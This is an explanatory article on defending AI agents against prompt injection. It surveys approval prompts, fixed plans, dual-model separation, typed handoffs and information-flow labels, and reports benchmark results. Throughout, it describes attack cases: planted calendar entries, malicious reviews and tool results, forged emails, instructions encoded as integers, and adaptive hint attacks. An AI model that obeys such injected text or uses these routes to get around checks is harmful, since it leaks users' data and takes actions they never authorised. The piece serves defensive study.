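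Approval prompts often don't tell users what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned approvals off or otherwise let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the user is approving whatever code the file contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show only the raw command on a single line.

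A hijacked agent can also keep asking. If a reviewer misses each harmful request with probability m, independently of the others, the chance of approving at least one of n requests is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests (m = 0.1) has about a 90% chance of letting at least one through after 22 of them. Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation also assumes a reviewer who starts at 90%. In it, a compromised model with no other restrictions eventually carried out a severe action in 92.6% of episodes even when the reviewer never tired, and in every episode when fatigue was included.

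They propose an approval budget, under which the harness automatically denies further requests after a fixed number. With a budget of three, the attacker's chance under the formula is 27%. The budget would also block a legitimate task that needs a fourth approval, so it works best when ordinary rules handle most calls. Keeping approval requests rare seems achievable in some settings. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that would need approval, and a rule-based gate in *LivePI* (2026) sent 0.89% of calls for review in normal use, although its rules didn't cover many of the tools.

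*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they usually depend on the user's approval or on a language model that reviews actions automatically, while many research systems enforce fixed rules. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed calls but not the tool results, so an instruction on a web page can't reach it directly. An attacker might still reach it through text the agent copies into a call's arguments. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, the reviewer missed 17%, often because it treated a vague request as permission.

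People seem to pay more attention when they have something more meaningful to review. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though they probably rejected some plans for their quality rather than their safety. Approving a plan also takes one decision instead of dozens, but it protects the user only if the agent can't depart from the plan once it starts reading.

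## What is gained by fixing the plan before reading untrusted content?

If an agent can revise its plan while it reads, whoever wrote the text can influence the revision. To prevent this, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that could do harm. Their principle also covers the agent's output, which shouldn't leak private data through a link or pass on instructions to another agent. Several designs try to follow this principle by fixing the agent's actions before it reads anything an outsider could have written.

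### Planning first, reading second

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the calendar task goes like this:

1. The model reads the user's request and writes a list of calls. It will read today's calendar, then send one email to john.doe@company.com. It leaves the body of the email blank.
2. The harness stores the list and accepts no further changes to it.
3. The harness reads the calendar, and the model writes the body from the entries.
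4. The harness sends the email to the stored address, and the task ends.

The model reads the "Budget review" entry in step 3, when only the email's body is still undecided. Even if the model then issues an inbox search, the harness won't run it, because it isn't on the list. So the security code never reaches the model and can't end up in the email. But the attacker can still rewrite the body.

Security engineers call this protection control-flow integrity. For an agent, it means that untrusted content cannot add an action to the authorised plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes it as the pattern's main security benefit, but also recommends least privilege and sandboxing. A fixed plan restricts the agent more than tool filtering does. With filtering alone, the assistant could email ten strangers, while the plan allows one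 email to John.

The protection depends on how much the plan specifies. If it fixes only the commands `find` and `mv`, an attacker can still misuse them. Some requests also need a flexible plan. To tell the user's regular collaborators about a holiday, an assistant has to work out who they are, and the number of emails varies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a sufficiently flexible plan to handle most requests to an email assistant. But under such a plan, an outsider who sends enough meeting invitations might count as a regular collaborator and receive the message.

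### A plan in the prompt is not enough

Many agents write a plan and then choose each action as a ReAct agent would, with the plan as just another part of the prompt. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such agents carry out their declared steps in order, using three models on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Runs that followed the plan |
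|---|---|---:|
| WebArena | Using websites | 42–68% |
| Mind2Web | Using websites | 28–45% |
| ALFWorld | Simulated household tasks | 22–27% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 12–25% |

Agents rarely followed long plans. On Mind2Web, Qwen3.6-35B followed 62.4% of its shortest plans but only 4.2% of those with more than ten steps.

An agent may have good reasons to leave its plan, and these benchmarks contain no attacks. But the test was also lenient, because it allowed extra actions between the planned steps. An agent that planned to read the calendar and then email John would have passed even if it emailed a stranger in between. A plan therefore protects the user only if the harness blocks every action outside it.

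Enforcing a plan's structure doesn't have to make an agent less capable. When Oota and colleagues ran each type of plan with software built to enforce it, the success rate rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. But some of these structures let the agent revise its remaining steps or try several plans, so the gains don't show that a completely fixed plan works better.

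### Keeping the planner away from the data

In the version of plan-then-execute above, the same model writes the plan and reads the calendar. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) revisits an April 2023 proposal to split this work between two models. A privileged model chooses the actions without ever reading untrusted content, which is left to a quarantined model that cannot call tools. The quarantined model's output is stored in an opaque variable, which the privileged model can pass on by name but cannot read.

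In the calendar task, the dual-model pattern works as follows:

1. The privileged model asks for today's calendar. The harness stores the entries as `$entries` and returns only that name.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to turn `$entries` into a readable schedule. The harness stores the answer as `$schedule`.
3. The privileged model asks the harness to email `$schedule` to John. The harness puts the actual text into the email just before sending it.

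If the quarantined model follows the instructions in the "Budget review" entry, it can write anything the attacker wants into `$schedule`. The privileged model still receives only the variable's name, so the attacker's text can't affect its next choice. The privileged model can therefore keep choosing actions during the task, as long as the choices don't depend on what the variables contain.

The arguments of those actions are less safe. Willison relays an example from researchers at Google DeepMind, in which a user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find both and send the document, but an attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The privileged model can't read the address, so it can't detect the change, and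 the agent sends the document to a stranger while still following its plan.

### Plans written as programs

In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program before the harness fetches any data. A program for Bob's document might look like this:

```python
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes)
title = ask_quarantined("Find the document Bob wants", notes)
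document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The model finishes writing the program before anyone opens the notes, unlike in ordinary code mode. An interpreter, software that carries out a program's instructions, then runs it. A program can contain loops and conditions, unlike a simple list of calls.

Google DeepMind's system CaMeL uses the program to protect the arguments as well. Its interpreter records where each value came from, who may read it, and which other values the program used to derive it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that checks the arguments and their records and allows or denies the call.

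In Bob's case, the interpreter marks the notes as untrusted, along with `address`, which it computes from them. If the policy for `send_email` requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter stops before sending the document. In Willison's account, the system could then ask the user to approve an unfamiliar address. The schedule for John would pass this check because the user named the recipient. An invented meeting in the body would also pass, unless the policy banned untrusted text from emails. Under that policy, the assistant couldn't send the schedule at all.

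CaMeL's records, which it calls capabilities, only describe a value. A separate policy determines what the agent may do with that value, whereas Hardy's capabilities themselves carry the right to use something.

Someone has to write those policies, and a general rule is easy to get wrong. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) criticise CaMeL's rule for payments in AgentDojo, which requires that the recipient come from the user and be allowed to see all the payment details. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the legitimate payment because the recipient's details come from the bill. If the user asks the agent to repay Joe for flowers and it looks up the price online, a malicious web page can raise the amount because the rule doesn't check it.

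The design also has a privacy benefit. Willison notes that the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the privileged model then sees the user's request but not their emails.

Because the program is written before anything runs, software can check it for problems first. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by translating the program into a model of every path it could take, then checking rules against all of them. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL alone would detect the missing approval only when the agent tried to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long investigation. The extension detects it before the first tool call and shows the privileged model the faulty path so that the model can repair the program. Because the extension assumes that any loop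 may run any number of times, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### Planning without seeing the tools

A planner that never reads the calendar usually still reads the tool descriptions, and a malicious server may have written some of them. Li, Mallick and colleagues, in *ACE*, a February 2026 paper, keep these descriptions away from the planner too. The name stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, and a request goes through four stages:

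1. The abstract planner reads the user's request and, if needed, a trusted note about the agent's environment. It invents the tools it needs, such as a file reader and an email sender, and writes a program that uses them. This is the abstract plan.
2. The concrete planner matches each invented tool to an installed one, which turns the abstract plan into a concrete plan. A language model judges each possible match separately, so a malicious description cannot talk it out of using a competing tool.
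3. A static check examines the program without running it and rejects any flow of data that breaks the user's rules.
4. The harness runs the program, with each tool in its own restricted environment.

Suppose a plan loads the user's bank details and passes them to an email tool that is allowed to receive personal data but not financial data. The static check traces the details from one call to the other and rejects the plan. It can also find less obvious leaks, such as a loop that sends an empty variable on the first pass, then fills it with bank details and sends those on the second.

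In one demonstration, a user asks for taxi fares from two apps. One app is malicious and returns a sentence telling the agent to report a higher fare for its competitor. IsolateGPT, an earlier system, follows the instruction. In ACE, the program requires a fare from each app, so it reports an error for the malicious app and the correct fare for the other.

ACE never ran the attacker's tool in InjecAgent's 1,054 test cases. It ran the tool the user needed in 60.2% to 85.3% of cases, depending on the model. The perfect security score is expected from this design, because the attacks arrive in tool results and no model chooses a tool after reading those results. The score shows that the software worked as intended, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of attack.

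On ASB, ACE ran an attacker's tool in 3 of 2,000 trials, each time because the tool suited the user's request. Li, Mallick and colleagues reasonably don't count these as successful injections. Still, a malicious developer could get a tool into the plan by describing it as doing something useful, and would then receive any data the static check let through.

Neither benchmark tests whether ACE's answers are correct. On another benchmark that does, ACE with GPT-4.1 succeeded on 95% of tasks with one tool, 80% of tasks with 26 tools, and 85.7% of questions about a database. It took about 12 to 21 seconds per request.

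There is no formal proof that ACE's static check catches every leak, because Python's behaviour is hard to analyse completely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) raises similar concerns about CaMeL's restricted Python and recommends a language designed for security.

### What a fixed plan leaves exposed

An attacker can mislead the user without changing any action. If the user asks for a summary of today's meetings, the quarantined model might leave one out or add a fraudulent link, and the harness will display the result as planned.

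These designs also treat everything in the user's request as trusted. If the user has pasted in a stranger's text, the privileged model reads it while writing the plan, so an action chosen by an attacker may become part of the authorised plan, which the harness then enforces.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest limiting this problem by deleting the request once the agent no longer needs it. For example, a customer might tell a car dealer's chatbot to offer a huge discount. The chatbot can turn the request into a database search, delete the request and write its reply from the search results alone. The customer's instruction is then no longer in the model's context when it writes the reply, although the request can still affect the search.

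Agents that delegate work can also lose the separation between instructions and data. One CaMeL agent might include a value from a tool result in its instructions to another, which treats those instructions as trusted and plans from them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an extended interpreter that keeps such values out of the instructions and passes them separately, with records of their origin.

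Branch steering also remains possible if the plan contains a condition. The agent stays within its authorised plan in all of these cases.

### When the data determines the next step

Some requests don't contain enough information for the agent to make a plan. In an example from *Trident* (2026), a manager has forwarded a caterer's email with an invoice and several requests, and the user asks the agent to take care of them. The agent can't know which tool calls it needs, or how many, until it has read the email.

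AgentDojo contains few tasks like this. *Trident* counts 20 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as dependent on the data, but this category is broader than the 6 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan. *Trident* therefore introduces ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks. In 43 of them, part of the plan depends on untrusted content.

CaMeL blocked every attack on both benchmarks but failed many ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo without attacks, it reduced the share of tasks completed from 82.5% to 42.3% with GPT-4.1, and from 86.6% to 46.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On ReplanInject, it completed only 7.4% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) had earlier described CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Differences in the models and test conditions may explain some of the disagreement. In the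 later tests, a denied call ended the run, whereas a real system could ask the user.

The failures also had causes other than the fixed plan. CaMeL completed 116 of 1,215 ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1, counting runs both with and without attacks. In 574 of the others, its policy denied a call that depended on untrusted data but contained nothing from the attacker. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract information the program needed. Better policies and extraction might therefore recover some of the failed tasks, but neither would help when the program lacks the necessary steps.

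### Why replanning reopens the channel

Even a predictable task can need a new plan. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service, but the service has retired the web address in the agent's plan. An agent that can replan would read the current documentation and switch to the new address, while one with a fixed plan would keep making the same failed call. The plan could include a branch for this error, but nobody can foresee every error. When an agent is debugging software, for example, each fix may reveal a different problem.

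Error messages can carry injections, so an agent that reads them before replanning is reading untrusted text again, and the original plan no longer protects the user. Xiang and colleagues argue that agents still need to replan, and that the harness should first reduce the feedback to a narrow, structured form.

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) does this for a planner that assigns work to several agents, any of which may be malicious. When an agent fails, it chooses a reason from a fixed list, such as "endpoint access denied" or "information not found", and the planner sees only a standard description of that reason, not the agent's own words. The planner can then change the unfinished steps using seven operations, such as repeating a step, giving it to another agent or inserting a new one. The harness checks every new plan against the original policies and asks the user before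 granting any extra permission.

The test used 14 tasks that require replanning. The table compares Kaer with ControlValve, an earlier defence, and with Magentic-One, an undefended system whose planner reads the agents' replies.

| System | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6-sol | Attacks blocked, GPT-5.6-terra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Magentic-One | 35.0% | 47.8% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% | 80.4% |
| Kaer | 92.3% | 88.0% |

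Without attacks, Kaer completed about 65% of the tasks with either model. In most of the successful attacks, a malicious agent avoided the failure reports by claiming to have succeeded and returning a harmful result, which Kaer accepted without checking. Adding a check by a language model raised the share of attacks blocked from about 87% to 96.8%.

*Trident* allows the data more influence over the plan but sets a limit on it. The planner can ask a quarantined model questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the caterer's email contains an invoice. Each answer uses part of an influence budget, β, measured in bits. Reports on whether a call or question succeeded can use a separate feedback budget, σ. If everything else stays the same, an attacker can choose between at most

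2^(β + σ)

sequences of visible actions. With both budgets at zero, the attacker cannot change the sequence at all. Every action must also pass a policy that an administrator wrote in advance.

Under attack, Trident completed between 54.2% and 74.2% of ReplanInject tasks, depending on the model. When the simulated user approved every request, at most 4.8% of attacks succeeded. None succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, but real users are unlikely to be so reliable. Most successful attacks came from tasks like the caterer's email, where the attacker's demand looks like one more item on the list.

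The budgets in these tests were too high to stop anything. A typical run used 19 to 26 bits of the influence budget, and 19 bits allow 524,288 possibilities. The protection came instead from hiding the text from the planner, enforcing the policies and asking the user.

### Checking one step at a time

A looser approach is to let the agent read everything and check each action just before it runs. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) give a practical reason for this in *ActGuard*. In their tests without attacks, a plan made at the start matched what the agent did in only 10% to 16% of cases, compared with 59% to 72% for predictions made one step ahead.

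ActGuard checks actions as follows:

1. When the agent chooses an action, it also predicts one to three tools that it might use next.
2. If the next action uses a different tool, ActGuard looks for the passage that caused the change. If the tool matches the prediction, it looks for the source of the arguments, such as an email address.
3. A second language model, the verifier, judges whether the suspicious passages contain an injection.
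4. If they do, ActGuard hides them and the agent chooses again. Otherwise, the action goes ahead, even if the agent hadn't predicted it.

Suppose the calendar assistant predicts that it will send an email next, but after reading the calendar it asks to search the inbox. To find the cause, ActGuard compares the probability of the proposed tool, f, with that of the most likely predicted tool, g. If H is everything the agent has read and done so far, the proposed tool's advantage is

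m(H) = log P(f | H) / |f| − log P(g | H) / |g|,

where |f| and |g| are the numbers of tokens in the tools' names. ActGuard then removes a passage s and calculates how much of the advantage disappears:

Δ(s) = m(H) − m(H without s).

A positive result means the passage made the proposed tool more likely relative to the predicted one. Removing the "Budget review" entry should make an inbox search much less likely, so the entry would get a high score and go to the verifier. An honest notice about a retired web address might also get a high score, but the verifier should let it through.

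Wang and colleagues compared ActGuard with other defences on AgentDyn, where the agent often has to follow helpful instructions in the data. These results are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | Seconds per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 51.1% | 35.4% | 54 |
| Tool filtering | 5.9% | 5.4% | 25 |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 212 |
| ActGuard | 2.1% | 47.5% | 106 |

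ActGuard did far better than CaMeL at completing tasks, but it doesn't provide control-flow integrity. The main model reads the attacker's text, and another language model decides whether that text is malicious. An injection that takes effect a step later might also influence the prediction ActGuard uses for comparison. The check on arguments could still catch such an attack. Removing that check raised the attack success rate on one part of AgentDyn from 3.0% to 24.5%.

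Wang and colleagues also tried repeating the malicious text many times and telling the verifier to call it harmless. Neither attack raised the success rate. But they didn't use the kind of automated search that Nasr and colleagues used to break most of the defences they tested, so a determined attacker might do better. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack, which makes it the safer choice when a task is predictable enough to plan in advance. However, the agent using CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn.

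## How can an agent use what it reads without taking orders from it?

An agent cannot plan some tasks without reading untrusted content. A bug report on a public software project describes what goes wrong and often where, but anyone can file one. Without the report, an agent has to guess where the bug is among thousands of files. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.2 agent that could read the code but received nothing from the reports. It fixed none of the 232 bugs, while an ordinary agent fixed 61.2%.

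Opaque variables don't solve this problem, because the privileged model needs some information about the bug to choose which file to open. That information has to reach the model in a form that can't work as an instruction.

### Sending values instead of text

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2026) lets the quarantined model return four types of value to the privileged model: integers, floating-point numbers, booleans, and enums whose options the designer writes in advance. A set of these values, called a handoff, can contain lists and nested records as long as every value inside them has one of the four types. Free text can leave the quarantined model only as an opaque variable.

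For the bug-fixing agent, the handoff has two fields about the bug and a list of suspicious code regions, each described by four more fields. The last column of the table shows what an attacker could do by controlling each field.

| Field | Type | Content | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bug_category` | Enum, 52 options | Kind of bug, such as "race condition" | Suggest the wrong kind of fault |
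| `fix_scope` | Enum, 3 options | Small, multi-site or complex fix | Make the agent change too little or too much |
| `file_index` | Integer | The file's position in a sorted list | Point to any file in the project |
| `role` | Enum, 8 options | Why the region matters, such as "suspected to contain the bug" | Present sound code as faulty |
| `start_line`, `end_line` | Integers | Where the region begins and ends | Pick out any lines in the file |

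The quarantined model can't return a file's name, because a name is text. The harness therefore numbers the project's files beforehand and replaces each number in the handoff with the real path. The agent then works as follows:

1. The quarantined model reads the bug report, explores a copy of the code and returns the handoff.
2. A planner reads the handoff, explores a clean copy and writes three possible plans in ordinary English.
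3. A judge, which may read the bug report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
4. The privileged model receives the handoff and the chosen plan, and fixes the bug in another clean copy.

The plans are free text, but the planner has never read the report, so the attacker can't put a sentence into them. An attacker who hijacks the judge can at most make it choose the worst of the three plans.

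### Can a number carry an instruction?

Integers can represent instructions, because computers already store text as numbers. Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer can't, because an instruction requires some free text. But in ASCII, "r" is 114 and "m" is 109, so "rm", a command that deletes files, can be written as 114 × 256 + 109 = 29,293. A 40-character sentence becomes an integer of about 96 digits. A list of small integers would also work, with one character code in each entry.

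An unrestricted integer can encode a sentence, but the designer can mostly prevent this by limiting each number's range, such as 0 to 10 for a rating. The harness can also reject a file index or line number that doesn't exist.

Lists need a length limit too, which Jacob and colleagues impose to prevent what they call decoding attacks. In a project with 1,000 files of 1,000 lines each, one code region can carry up to about 33 bits: 10 for the file, 3 for the role and 10 for each of the two line numbers. Ten regions can carry up to about 330 bits, enough for about 50 characters of printable text.

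A message encoded as numbers is harmless unless the receiver decodes it. Ordinary code that uses a number to open a file never turns that number into words. A language model might recognise a list of character codes, but it is unlikely to interpret line numbers as a message, and the harness has already replaced the file numbers with paths.

An attacker can also use a number to point to text, which is probably the more practical attack. If an outsider once contributed a comment or a test file to the project, a hijacked quarantined model could direct the privileged model to those lines. The design keeps the bug report away from the privileged model but treats the project's code as trusted.

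### What the three experiments found

Jacob and colleagues also built a shopping agent and a scheduling agent. The shopping agent worked in a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. Its quarantined model scored each customer review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and, separately, on its relevance. The privileged model received the median of each score and the number of reviews. The scheduling agent negotiated meetings by email. Its quarantined model turned the other person's messages into a list of suggested time slots, all from a fixed set, and stored the meeting's description as an opaque variable.

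| Agent | Model | Benign utility, undefended | Benign utility, with handoff | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, with handoff |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

Each experiment used one fixed attack text. The malicious review warned that the product was a banned substance, the malicious email asked for the user's calendar data, and the malicious bug report asked for an extra file. None of them targeted the handoff, for example by telling the quarantined model to return a false score. The zeros therefore confirm that the software worked as intended, but the security claim depends on the design, which keeps the attacker's wording away from the privileged model.

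The scheduling test also counted a leak only when an email contained a marker phrase from the user's private event descriptions. An outsider can still learn when the user is busy by proposing one time slot after another, as with any scheduling assistant.

The handoff did not measurably reduce performance in the first two tasks, probably because a few numbers or time slots contain most of what the agent needs. In bug fixing, it reduced the agent's successes by about a third, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of natural-language context in real bug reports. They consider the resulting 45.0% success rate substantial and compare it with the 48.0% that Claude Sonnet 3.7 achieved undefended on a similar set of bugs. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 is much older than GPT-5.2, so the comparison also shows how much of GPT-5.2's ability the handoff removed. Finding a suitable schema took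 considerable testing on a separate set of bugs, and a developer might have to repeat this for each new kind of task.

### Short hints instead of types

Hu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tried to recover the lost usefulness by allowing a little free text. One model reads the bug report and sends hints of at most 100 characters to a second model, which does the work. The first model can see the second's progress, so it only has to supply what is missing. A detector checks each hint for injections, and the second model's prompt includes a warning that hints are untrusted.

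With GPT-5.2, this agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, slightly more than the undefended agent. Static attacks never succeeded against it, but they succeeded 97.0% of the time against the undefended agent. Hu and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, in which a language model spent up to 100 rounds improving a malicious hint. The bug report told the first model to copy the hint word for word, which it did every time in a separate test. The full attack succeeded in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%. The researchers reran those 11 cases five times each, and the attack never succeeded again, so chance seems to play a large part.

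A success rate of 4.7% is low for an attack designed against the defence, but the typed handoff rules out this attack altogether. The hint design assumes that a short injection will rarely both fool a strong model and get past the detector. Longer hints made the agent more useful and easier to attack, and the 100-character version cost about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent.

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested a looser design, in which one agent reads untrusted content and passes a JSON summary to another agent that has the tools. Injected content appeared in 63.7% of the summaries. The second agent mostly didn't act on it, but the format didn't guarantee this.

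### Reading documents one at a time

If one model reads a hundred documents together, a single malicious document can affect its judgement of all the others. The map-reduce pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues adapt from distributed computing, avoids this by giving each document to a separate quarantined model. In their example, a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department:

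1. In the map step, a separate model reads each file and returns a boolean for whether it contains an invoice.
2. In the reduce step, the agent collects the files marked true and sends them.

An injection in a malicious file can now only cause that file to be included. The attacker could have done the same by writing a real invoice, so the injection gains them very little. But the second step has to attach the files without a model reading them, because if the model that writes the email also reads the invoices, it can follow instructions hidden in them.

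The shopping agent uses the same pattern for reviews, and taking the median score adds some protection against false ones. If four honest reviews score 8, 8, 9 and 9, and a malicious one scores 0, the mean falls from 8.5 to 6.8 but the median falls only to 8. An attacker who writes more than half the reviews can set the median to any score they like.

With context minimisation, an agent reads untrusted text first and acts only after that text has been deleted. The car dealer's chatbot, for example, turns a customer's request into a database search and then deletes the request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also suggest the pattern for chatbots that answer questions about medication leaflets or help with medical diagnosis. The harness also has to delete any free text the model wrote after reading the request, since that text may repeat the attacker's instructions. It should keep only something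 narrow, such as a search with fixed fields.

### Labels that follow the data

Text that a handoff keeps from the privileged model can still reach it later. When the scheduling agent books a meeting, the harness copies the opaque description into the user's calendar, which the privileged model reads when it schedules the next meeting. An outsider could therefore plant something like the "Budget review" entry in one task and have the privileged model read it in another, unless the calendar records that an outsider wrote the description.

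Information-flow control deals with this by attaching labels to data and updating them as the data moves. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, uses two kinds of label. The integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result is untrusted if either piece is. Only people who may read both can read the result:

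readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Ann, Bob and Cara may read x, and Bob, Cara and Dan may read y, then only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both.

The model's context also has a label, which combines the labels of everything in it. Whatever the model writes inherits this label, because the harness can't determine which passages influenced the output. One untrusted email therefore makes the whole context and every later tool call untrusted.

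Before each call, the harness applies one or both of these rules, depending on the tool:

- A call with consequences must come from a trusted context and have trusted arguments.
- A call that sends data out may only send it to people who are allowed to read it.

Suppose the calendar assistant reads the "Budget review" entry and then tries to email a security code to a stranger. The first rule blocks the call because the context is untrusted, and the second blocks it because the stranger isn't allowed to read the code. But the first rule also blocks the legitimate email to John Doe, because the assistant has read the same entry.

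FIDES avoids many of these false alarms by hiding data in an opaque variable whenever the data would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner can still see other fields, such as a sender's address verified by the mail server. A designer can also relax the first rule for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message body.

When the planner needs to know something about hidden data, it can ask a quarantined model a question with a restricted answer. For example, a user might ask the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

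1. The harness reads the emails and hides their contents in variables.
2. The quarantined model answers whether there is a meeting request, and the planner sees only true or false.
3. If the answer is true, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
4. The planner asks the harness to create an event from that variable, without seeing what it contains.

The boolean is still labelled untrusted, but a policy can accept it because of its type. An attacker can control whether the event appears and what it contains, but can't make the planner do anything else.

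Labels follow data only when the agent copies or transforms it. If the agent's choice of tool depends on a secret, someone who can see which tools it calls may learn something about the secret. FIDES allows this leak because preventing it would mean blocking almost any visible action after the agent reads private data.

Systems that keep more detailed records, such as CaMeL, can enforce rules that labels can't express. But *SPA* (2026) points out that these systems need a separate policy for every tool, whereas labels apply one rule to all tools.

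### What FIDES achieved

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. These counts exclude cases that the Microsoft researchers judged not to be real injections, including some in which the attack changed only the wording of a text.

The zero needs some qualification because the researchers decided which data was untrusted by marking every field that at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used. A real developer has no such list and might trust a field that turns out to be dangerous. The tested version also left out enforced output types, so the experiment provides no evidence about letting a boolean through.

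The table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks in each of AgentDojo's applications.

| Application | Ordinary planner, no checks | Ordinary planner, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In three of the four applications, hiding data restored part of the drop in completed tasks that the checks had caused. In travel, the checks rarely blocked anything, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were by design, because several of the tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the first rule forbids.

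A real agent could ask the user before giving up, so *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counts how many approvals an agent needs. The paper's system, Prudentia, extends FIDES by giving the planner information about the labels and rules so that it can avoid blocked calls. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals across all completed tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. Completion rates were about the same, at 73.2% for Prudentia and 75.7% for FIDES.

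Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document, which changes its label to trusted. Kolluri and colleagues note that if an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. This saves effort but makes a mistake more serious, because a user who misses one malicious item has approved it along with the rest.

### Taking orders and being misinformed

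A handoff can contain no instructions and still be false. A malicious reviewer can get a bad product a high score. An attacker can falsely report that the login page rejects valid users and point to the code that checks passwords. The agent might then weaken that check, even though every field of the handoff was valid.

In these examples, the agent keeps its control-flow integrity because it takes no unauthorised action. But it loses its data-flow integrity, which requires arguments and outcomes to stay within what the user authorised, even when they depend on untrusted content.

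Jacob and colleagues exclude false inputs from their threat model because the agent is still doing the task it was given. They acknowledge that an attacker could fill the handoff with misleading information, but call this "arguably distinct from prompt injection".

This boundary makes sense because no type can distinguish a correct line number from an incorrect one, so a design that relies on types cannot prevent deception. Deception also needs a different remedy, because the agent needs evidence from elsewhere to check whether a claim is true. False facts can fool people too, as Shi and colleagues argued about hotel listings.

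The boundary is harder to justify when the attacker hijacks the quarantined model. A malicious reviewer can write nonsense followed by an instruction to return a score of 10. If the quarantined model obeys, the privileged model receives the same number that honest praise would produce. This false score results from prompt injection, so the boundary excludes part of the problem the design is meant to solve.

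Attackers can also forge the information that an agent uses to decide what to trust. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an email whose body imitates a second email from someone the user knows. The agent continues with the user's task but attributes the attacker's text to the wrong person. Against several recent defences, ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while forged data succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. Choi and colleagues conclude that neither a fixed plan nor the dual-model pattern prevents these attacks, but that tracking data can if the policies are detailed enough. A label helps because the harness marks the whole body, including the forged sender's name, as untrusted before any model reads it.

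*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) lists misinformation as a separate type of attack on agents, because false claims can change which tool an agent chooses or what values it passes. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) argues that agents need to check facts as a security measure. One of his examples is a website that falsely promises to refund 90% of a ticket's price after three days. An agent looking for the cheapest ticket may buy that one, even though the page contains no command.

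Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 misleading documents about subjects such as charities, finance and health. Each model had to decide whether to include each document in a summary for the user. On average, they included 88.6%, from 61.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 98.3% for three other models. Adding a warning about the source and a sentence refuting the document cut this to 10% or less for every model but one, which included 31.7%.

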